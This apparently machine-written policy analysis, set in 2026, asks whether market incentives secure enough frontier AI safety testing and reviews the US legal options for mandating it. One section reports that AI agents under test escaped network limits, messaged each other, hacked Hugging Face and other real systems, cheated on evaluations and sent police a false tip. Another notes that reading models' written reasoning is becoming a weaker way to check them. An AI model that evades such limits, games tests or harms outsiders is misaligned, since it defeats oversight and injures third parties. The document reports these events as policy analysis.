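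"Morally binding", an odd phrase for a safety standard, means that a company ought to keep its word, but the accord does not make breaking it illegal. The accord is closer to the commitments that Biden obtained in July 2023, when seven companies promised at the White House to do internal and external testing, than to a constitution, which courts can enforce. Trump's administration had spent its first year attacking Biden's approach to AI as too burdensome, but the voluntary part of that approach looked much like this accord.

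Companies keep a promise of this kind to avoid embarrassment, so outsiders need to be able to tell when a company breaks it. In autumn 2026 they had little information to judge by, because the White House was withholding its testing framework and the government's main civilian testers had published no assessment of a new American model. A former employee or a security researcher might still expose a broken promise, which gives companies that hope to sell to cautious customers some reason to keep theirs. But a company that quietly cut an external review short would have a good chance of not being caught.

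Six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News. It did point out that Trump had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force" and commissioned a report on AI risks from his council of science advisers. The White House gave no specific answers to the Associated Press' questions about the testing center, the obvious place to find people who could check whether companies were keeping the accord.

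## Whether market incentives would secure enough testing

The September 29 accord leaves AI companies to police themselves. That would matter much less if they had strong commercial reasons to test their models thoroughly. Companies would certainly do some testing even if no government asked, but people disagree about whether they would do enough. Economists expect a company to take too little care when it pays for the precautions but other people suffer most of the harm. Whether companies would test enough depends on how well this describes the developers of frontier models.

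### Reasons to trust the market

A company that caused a disaster would lose customers and face lawsuits from victims. If it went bankrupt, its owners would lose its future profits as well as its current assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company that mainly fears ruin from an accident can take more care than is good for society. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, on revenue of $3.7 billion the year before, so its owners had large expected profits to protect.

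After its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI delayed some training and the release of GPT-6 Astra while it reviewed its safety practices, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Business customers and insurers can also demand evidence of safety. Trout notes that developers can hardly sell to large companies without general liability and cyber insurance. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on AI and legal responsibility, big technology companies increasingly advertise their safety measures to stand out from competitors. The paper predicts that insurers will tie premiums to particular safety practices, as cyber insurers have done. A developer could then recover part of the cost of testing through lower premiums.

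Caution can even bring in money directly, as with Project Glasswing, whose partners would eventually pay for access. The US government has no authority over Z.ai, but the company at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The restriction was brief, and by mid-October GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on the cyber index on the research group Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

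Finally, developers know their models best. They can test throughout training, and they hold all the records. When Anthropic searched for cases where its models had attacked real systems, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. CAISI could not have done that on its small budget.

Developers also bring in outside evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). No government tester is publicly known to have that much access. The next month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models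 had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and this public disagreement shows that its review was more than an endorsement.

Anthropic still set the terms. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, though METR could tell readers about the removal. The terms had been stricter for an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic had the right to veto. Anthropic cut nothing from that review, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Anthropic seems to have used its powers with restraint, but a company with something to hide would presumably not invite METR in.

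### Reasons to expect too little testing

A dangerous model mostly hurts people who are not the developer's customers. Trout separates accidents that harm buyers from accidents that harm strangers, and expects competition to deal fairly well with the first kind. Chatbots that invent facts annoy paying customers, so a company that solved the problem would gain sales. But a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help may never have bought anything from the developer, so it cannot put pressure on the developer by switching to a competitor.

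Competition can further weaken the incentive to test, because every week of testing gives rivals a week to win customers. Safety research also costs a lot at the start, and rivals can often use the results for free, so each company has a reason to let another one pay. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, competition can lead a company to take more care or less. It takes less if it worries more about running out of money than about causing an accident. That probably fitted OpenAI better in 2024, when by one estimate it lost $5 billion while competing with companies as rich as Google.

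Buyers also struggle to judge the quality of a test. A hospital can compare two models' prices and speed, but it has no practical way to know whether a developer gave its model enough computing power in a hacking test. Even specialists disagree, as OpenAI and Irregular did about GPT-6 Astra. If buyers cannot recognize careful testing, they will not pay extra for it, and developers will be tempted to focus on whatever looks good in a launch document.

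It is unclear how much a developer would owe if a criminal misused its model, which weakens the threat of lawsuits. A victim might have to prove which model the attacker used, that the developer was careless, and that better testing would have prevented the attack.

Nor can a developer buy the government's secret knowledge about threats from an ordinary contractor, however strong its incentives.

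### One more week of testing

An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. A developer has finished a model and is deciding whether to test it for another week. The extra week would cost it $50 million, including lost sales, but would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by 2 percentage points, because testers would find some flaws and the developer would fix them.

Society gains 2 percent of $10 billion, or $200 million, from the week of testing, which is well above the $50 million it costs. But if the developer would bear only 10 percent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, the week is worth only $20 million to the developer, so it stops testing and releases the model. This can happen even if its executives are not reckless and have calculated the company's own costs and benefits correctly. The developer would continue testing only if it bore at least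 25 percent of the harm.

In general, a developer that looks only at its own costs keeps testing as long as

*s* × *p* × *H* ≥ *c*

where *s* is the share of the harm it bears, *p* is the reduction in the chance of harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *c* is the cost of the extra testing. The smallest sufficient share is *c* / (*p* × *H*), or 50/200 in this case.

In this example, the market produces some testing, but not enough. Later weeks of testing usually find fewer flaws, so even a developer that bore all of the harm would eventually stop, once another week cut the risk by less than half a percentage point. A developer that bore 10 percent of the harm would stop much sooner, when another week cut the risk by less than 5 percentage points.

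The table shows how different rules change the developer's decision.

| Situation | Gain to the developer | Cost to the developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears 10% of the harm | $20 million | $50 million | Stops |
| Bears 25% of the harm | $50 million | $50 million | Breaks even |
| Liable for all of it and able to pay | $200 million | $50 million | Tests |
| Liable for all of it but able to pay only $2 billion | $40 million | $50 million | Stops |
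| Liable for all of it, fully insured at a fixed premium | None | $50 million | Stops |
| Liable for all of it, fully insured, with a premium that reflects the risk | $200 million | $50 million | Tests |
| Bears 10% of the harm, but rivals must wait too | $20 million | $15 million | Tests |

Making developers legally liable for harm raises the share of it they expect to pay for, but only to the extent that they expect to lose in court. A developer that sees a one-in-five chance of paying for all of the harm bears 20 percent of it on average, which is still too little. The developer must also have the money. Trout considered whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while many startups probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have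 been able to raise the money if their investors had stayed calm.

Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay was not the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, because they believe they are in a race to decide humanity's future. This is only an intuition, but it points to a weakness in the example, which depends on executives responding to expected losses as an accountant would.

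Liability insurance does not by itself raise the developer's share of the harm, since an insurer pays only what the developer owes. If the developer owes 10 percent, the insurer saves at most $20 million from the extra week of testing and will not offer a larger discount. A fixed premium removes even that incentive, because the developer pays the same premium whether it tests or not. Insurers can counter this by inspecting their clients, setting conditions and charging riskier companies more.

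Few insurers cover the worst cases. Trout found that existing policies probably covered most small AI accidents in 2025, but almost certainly excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Government testers look for similar dangers. Trout would require the major developers to buy catastrophe cover, preferably from a single specialized insurer that they own together, and would forbid each from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Members of a shared insurer would have a reason to watch one another's testing, because they would have to help pay for one another's disasters.

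Trout does not expect the market to create such an insurer without a government mandate, so the most promising version of the insurance argument depends on a law. He works for an AI insurance company, which might make him more optimistic about insurance, although the company did not fund the research.

Stronger liability can also make companies more secretive. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that after an accident, insurers and their clients may turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers, and hide investigators' findings so they can't be used as evidence of negligence. It reports that there are already signs of this in cyber insurance. The remedies it proposes include disclosure requirements and a government database where companies could report incidents anonymously.

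Suppose $35 million of the $50 million is business the developer would lose to competitors while it waits. If a rule made them all test for the same extra week, the developer would not lose that business. The week would then cost the developer $15 million and be worth $20 million to it, so it would test even though its liability had not changed. The $35 million was never a loss to society as a whole, because competitors would have gained what the developer lost. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule that requires everyone to test for the extra week, even if it would not do so alone.

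### How companies kept their promises

The 2023 White House commitments offer a test of what companies do when nobody can punish them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. For each of the 16 companies that eventually signed, they looked for evidence of compliance in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024.

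The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80 and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, 13. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. (The paper gives two different averages for that commitment, 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results.)

The pattern fits the economic argument quite well. The market gives companies an obvious incentive to report what their models can do, and all 16 did. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger on the White House's list. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the American institute.

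These scores measure what companies disclosed, not what they did. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to explain how. The scoring also took judgment, and the two researchers scoring the items initially disagreed on about a quarter of them. The study therefore shows that the public could not confirm about half of the companies' promises, not that the companies broke them. That is still a serious problem for the market argument, because customers can only reward precautions they know about.

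Reports from inside OpenAI are more direct evidence of pressure to cut testing short. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, and that the tests were less thorough than before (summarized in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4's testers had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and one current tester called the change "reckless." Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, because automation can speed it up, but the testers also complained about quality. Both articles link the cuts to competition.

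Employees could press AI companies for more testing, because the companies depend on a small number of specialists and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. In November 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after the board fired Sam Altman, and Altman soon returned. Safety staff have had much less success. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and OpenAI disbanded the team. Such a resignation warns the public, but it also removes someone who might have argued for more testing.

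### When the tests themselves caused harm

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that models they were testing had attacked real organizations. The most serious case began at OpenAI, which was measuring how well its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and denied them internet access. But the design was flawed because the models could still reach Artifactory, an internal service for installing software packages, which was connected to the internet. The models, working as agents, used Artifactory to get onto the internet and to leave each other messages about what they had discovered.

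OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12 and the first unintended internet access to May 26. An OpenAI team noticed signs of both in late May. But the leaders who dealt with an Artifactory outage in early July did not know how significant the messages were, so OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing. The agents reached the internet again on July 8. By July 11 they were running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

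The agents were mostly trying to cheat by finding the answers elsewhere. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19, and the company disclosed its role on July 21.

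That announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found three break-ins within a day or so of starting. A misunderstanding with Irregular, which had built the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed anything. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing.

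In a smaller incident on July 18, a much weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it through a Philadelphia police form, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or enter personal data, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police treated the tip as spam.

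| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | From July 10 | July 19–20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic's first three cases | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | September |
| False police tip | July 18 | About two months later | October 9 |

Once the developers understood what had happened, they mostly behaved as the market argument predicts, doing much more than companies indifferent to their reputations would have done. OpenAI published a long technical report, paid for new safeguards and delayed training. Anthropic contacted its victims, and after the police tip it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both companies let METR investigate.

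The slow detection is harder to reconcile with that argument. Anthropic acknowledged that monitoring its test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The developer pays for such monitoring, but in these cases the lack of it mainly hurt other people. Chance also played a large part in the discoveries. Anthropic started looking only because OpenAI had gone public, and it might otherwise have taken much longer to find break-ins that dated back to April.

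Developers know their models better than anyone else does, but the incidents also suggest that this knowledge may not be enough. In July Anthropic attributed its cases mainly to operational mistakes. By September it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. It also found that its audits before release had given no sign of misbehavior this severe. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that reading the reasoning models write down as they work, one of the main ways of checking them, was becoming less effective.

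Government testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents in one of UK AISI's own exercises also acted against real people and organizations. Testing can therefore cause harm too, a risk the earlier example left out. If the extra week of testing had a 0.5% chance of itself causing a $10 billion harm, it would be worth a quarter less to society.

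### Officials have bad incentives too

Defenders of the market can reply that government reviewers would make different mistakes, some of which could be worse. The public blames an official who lets a dangerous model through, but rarely notices the benefits it loses when a good one is delayed. Suppose the developer in the example has already tested for many weeks, and another week would cut the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point. That week would be worth $10 million to society but cost $50 million. An official who pays none of the cost might still insist on it. A fixed limit, such as the 30 days in Order 14409, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

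Governments can also be slow for reasons unrelated to safety. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion in the industry over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

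Review also lets officials grant favors, such as early access to a strong model. There is no public evidence that the White House has used its partner lists to reward friends or punish enemies, but the lists are secret, so any would be hard to find. Governments can also leak secrets. Reporters learned some terms of the unpublished framework within days, and a model's weights would be a far more tempting target.

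A subtler danger is that an official who can delay a launch could ask the developer to change what its model tells people about elections or the president, and the developer might quietly agree. The worry has some basis, because in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of "ideological neutrality." That order covers government purchases, where any buyer may set terms. A similar demand during a safety review would be much harder to refuse or detect.

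These are good reasons to limit what reviewers may ask for and how long they may take. They are weaker reasons to leave testing to the market, because a badly run government review does not make a developer pay for the harm its model does to outsiders. On the evidence so far, commercial incentives lead companies to test a good deal for faults that customers notice and to respond vigorously once an accident becomes public, but they have been much less reliable at preventing harm to outsiders.

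### Models that escape both

American customers and officials have little influence over a foreign company that publishes its model weights. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a slightly smaller gap in July, down from between six and ten months for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the difference does not show that the gap has widened since July.

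The open models also have weaker protections. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In late October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers are already experimenting with such tools. In August security researchers said that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

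The arrival of open models reduces what testing a closed model can achieve. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that their progress had already overtaken the debate about restricting closed models by June, but this goes too far, because even a few months' head start helps defenders. Suppose that an open model would later cause half of the harm in the example anyway. The extra week of testing would then be worth $100 million to society, still twice its cost, but a developer would keep testing only if it bore at least 50 percent of the harm, instead of 25.

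## What legal footing would make testing last

If AI companies on their own test too little to protect outsiders, someone has to require more testing, and that requirement has to outlast the officials who introduced it. No federal arrangement has done this so far. Congress never voted on any of these arrangements, so officials have been able to change them without it.

### Who can end each arrangement

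The table compares the instruments American officials have used with two sturdier ones, a finished regulation and a statute written for the purpose.

| Instrument | Who can end it | How fast | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company agreement | Either side | At once, if it is not legally binding | Usually nobody |
| Executive order | The president | The same day | Nobody, to keep it in force |
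| CAISI as an office | The commerce secretary | Days or weeks | Probably nobody |
| CAISI's budget | Congress | At the next yearly budget | Nobody |
| Reporting duty under the Defense Production Act | The president | The same day | A company that has to report |
| Export control | The Commerce Department | The same day | The developer and perhaps its customers, on limited grounds |
| Finished regulation | The agency that wrote it | Often a year or more | Companies and others it affects |
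| Statute | Congress, normally with the president | Months at least | Whoever the statute allows |

A company can sometimes go to court when the government asks too much of it, but a hospital worried that models are tested too little cannot, because no one has a legal duty to the hospital to test them.

Company agreements are the easiest to leave. Google DeepMind could withdraw six months into its 36-month memorandum with Britain. Microsoft's research contract with NIST is more formal, though contracts of that type usually let either party leave with written notice.

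Executive orders bind agencies only until a president revokes or changes them. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticized Executive Order 14409 for relying on broad executive discretion and trying to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, viewed the order more favorably, as the framework for a workable system that Trump had failed to make mandatory. These criticisms are compatible, because the order let companies refuse to participate and let officials decide how to proceed case by case.

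No statute sets out CAISI's duties, and Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the center. Its funding is also insecure. It had about $15 million in 2026, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that had to last two years. Relying on a loan makes it hard to recruit specialists from OpenAI. Congress could also weaken the center without abolishing it, by appropriating less money.

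The Defense Production Act and the export control laws are much stronger, because companies that ignore them face penalties. But Congress wrote them for other purposes and left the decision to use them almost entirely to the executive branch. Most of the Defense Production Act also lapses unless Congress renews it periodically.

A finished regulation would have been harder to undo. An agency that wants to withdraw one generally has to publish its plan, take comments and justify the decision, and a court can reject its reasons. The Supreme Court did so in 1983, after the Reagan administration dropped a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts. The Biden administration's proposed rule on quarterly reports could have had this protection, but it came too late. Congress can cancel recent rules by a simple majority under a special procedure, and the Congress that met in January 2025 could probably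 have used it on any rule the Commerce Department finished in autumn 2024.

These are the main reversals since 2023.

| Date | Instrument | What was lost |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | Order 14110, using the Defense Production Act | The legal duty to report training plans and test results |
| June 3, 2025 | The commerce secretary's control of the AI Safety Institute | The institute's name and some of its freedom to study risks nobody had yet demonstrated |
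| April 2026 | Appointment of CAISI's director | The new director, after four days |
| May 8, 2026 | Announcement of agreements with three companies | Official public confirmation that the agreements existed |
| May 21, 2026 | Draft executive order on testing | 60 of the 90 days of government access, once Trump signed a revised order in June |
| June 2026 | Instruction to CAISI to pause its public reports | Some of CAISI's freedom to publish |
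| June 12, 2026 | Export control on two Anthropic models | All customers' access, until the government relented later that month |

Only the first of these followed an election. Five of the seven fell between April and mid-June 2026, and the last came with very little warning.

### Do existing laws reach AI models?

The executive branch could require review without new legislation if an existing statute already allowed it. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad power to collect information from industry, and Order 14110 asked companies only for reports. Requiring them to hand over the model itself would be a larger step, although a government lawyer could argue that the model is the best information about what it can do. The act also lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, so officials might try to order early access to a model as they would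 a physical good such as steel, though this use of the act is untested.

Blocking a release would be harder to justify. The act exists mainly to make sure industry produces what national defense needs, and keeping a civilian product off the market is nearly the opposite.

Export controls look more promising for the government. Congress gave the Commerce Department wide authority over technology with military uses, and a model that can break into computer networks plausibly qualifies. The department can also move quickly, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the procedures and court review that apply to other agencies' decisions.

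Using a hosted model is hard to classify as an "export." A customer in London who uses Claude receives only its answers, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. The government could reply that some answers, such as a working attack on a browser, are themselves controlled technology. But that would justify requiring a license for those answers, and hardly for ordinary ones such as recipes.

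The controls are also poorly suited to protecting Americans from a dangerous model, because they restrict only foreign users. Unlike Anthropic in June, a developer with good identity checks could keep selling to Americans, including criminals. The controls therefore become less effective as companies get better at checking nationality.

Recent Supreme Court decisions make creative readings of old statutes riskier. In 2022 the court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. In February 2026 it ruled that an emergency powers statute did not let the president impose tariffs, although the text mentions regulating imports. Judges give presidents more room on national security, and a short control on two models is a much smaller claim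 of power than permanent review of every frontier model. So a permanent testing system would probably fare worse in court than an emergency order based on the same statute.

Free speech is the other objection. In the 1990s the government required a license to export encryption software, even by posting it online. Daniel Bernstein, who had written such a program as a graduate student, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed that source code was speech and that the license requirement unlawfully restrained people from publishing it. The full court then decided to rehear the case and the government loosened its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

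It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to AI. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads. Someone who publishes weights could answer that researchers study them and build on them. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a chatbot, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

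The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because the developer is publishing the model's weights rather than selling a service. Export rules also generally exempt published material. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the court's rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating these models. This is a serious gap in federal authority, and a new statute might not close it completely, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment.

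For closed models, careful drafting would help a lot. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and go to court to defend a ban. A review of hacking ability with a short deadline and a prompt hearing before a judge would be much easier to defend than the process OpenAI went through with GPT-5.6, which had neither.

### Writing CAISI into law

The least ambitious proposal in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would do little more than make CAISI permanent. The bill, which the House Science Committee took up in late June 2026, would write the center's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the ceiling set by House appropriators. It also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense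 departments, since the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth may conflict with safety.

The bill would not require any company to hand over a model, and CAISI could not block one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected it to let the center do what it already does, "but maybe a little bit better." The gain would be modest but not trivial, because a commerce secretary could no longer close the center on a whim, and specialists might be more willing to work there. The bill would probably not have saved the May announcement or the public reports, unless Congress also told the center to publish.

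Progress has been slow even for bills like this. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a much larger change in a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The draft is dated June 2, the day Trump signed Order 14409. It would have written CAISI into law, authorized $100 million for it and moved it out of NIST.

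According to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, CAISI would have left most of the testing to private "independent verification organizations." It would have licensed them to audit the largest developers, which the draft defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue. Companies would have needed an auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations.

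The draft drew opposition because it would have overridden many state AI laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called that a "non-starter," and most Democrats disliked it too. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it was worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law.

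On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* welcomed the seven-week turnaround from draft to bill and described three tiers of developer, annual audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets the entry threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same number as in Order 14110, and places the biggest developers in higher tiers based on their AI spending. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

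*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) was mainly about very large disasters. It defined a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model that helped criminals rob ten thousand small firms separately might never meet that definition, even if the total losses exceeded $1 billion.

This version would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. It would still override some state law, but less of it. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the federal rules would take precedence over new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, while states would generally keep control over how people use AI. The bill went to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*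 (2026) lists it as still pending there.

Trahan has since revised the bill so that it would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte's name is no longer on it, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

### Three bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, have written a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

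| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power over releases | Government can block a dangerous model | Developer needs approval first | Commerce secretary can block a dangerous model |
| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval required for each advanced model | Yes |
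| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Backing | Democratic sponsor, talks with a Republican | Democratic sponsor | Two Democrats and one Republican |

MONITOR would turn the informal approvals of summer 2026 into a licensing system. Critics of those approvals might find it an improvement, since the requirements would at least be set out in law. In September, Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) for independent monitors inside AI companies, and for legislation to make the requirement apply to every company, not just the willing ones.

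The SAFE draft goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use and again before release, so it addresses accidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before any release, more directly than any other proposal. CAISI could also require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties.

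The sponsors describe the bill more cautiously. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the emergency authority "targeted" and says it is limited to models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Beyer was still asking experts for suggestions.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If the bill had become law the day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, most of those measures would not apply until October 2027.

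### Who should run the tests?

FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers, while SAFE relies on government staff. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, favors private verifiers. It argues that the necessary tests do not exist yet, so funding CAISI to run tests would leave it with too few to run, while competing verifiers might invent better ones. Under the Obernolte–Trahan proposal, which the article supports, verifiers would monitor developers continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. An attorney general could ask a court to stop a release that a verifier considered too dangerous.

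The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) leans instead toward government testing. It argues that because there are only about five frontier labs, government testing could be faster and more independent than creating an industry of private assessors. It also warns that a legal requirement to pass a government assessment is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to carry one out.

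The government route seems better for cyber and weapons tests, which depend on secret knowledge. Private verifiers make more sense for checking whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which requires patience more than secret knowledge. An office with a few times CAISI's current staff could handle the testing workload, which is too much for CAISI now. If five labs each released a major model every three months and each review took 30 days, the testers would have 20 reviews a year, with between one and two under way on an average day.

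### What happened in the Senate

Senators have had such bills for more than a year. In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed a testing program in the Department of Energy. According to the bill text in AGORA, the program was meant to give Congress evidence from actual tests before it decided how to regulate. The program would have started within 90 days, and companies that did not comply would have faced fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill went to the Commerce Committee and did not advance further.

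A year later, after the summer's accidents, senators from both parties were negotiating again. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. A coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies objected to that trade. In a September 16 letter published by ARI (2026), the groups wrote that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow." They asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

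By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his bill for mandatory reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single senator can defeat such a request, so its failure is little evidence of how a normal vote would have gone.

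The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. That should help bills like these reach a vote, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Republican support would still matter. A bill that leaves state laws alone may win some Republicans, since Maloy wants room for Utah's own safeguards and Roy rejected the override of state laws in June. Passage in 2027 still looks less likely than not, unless a serious accident changes the politics.

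### State and European law

While Congress argued, California and New York passed their own laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that state and international rules are converging on one main requirement, that developers write and publish a safety framework. None of the state rules requires outside testing.

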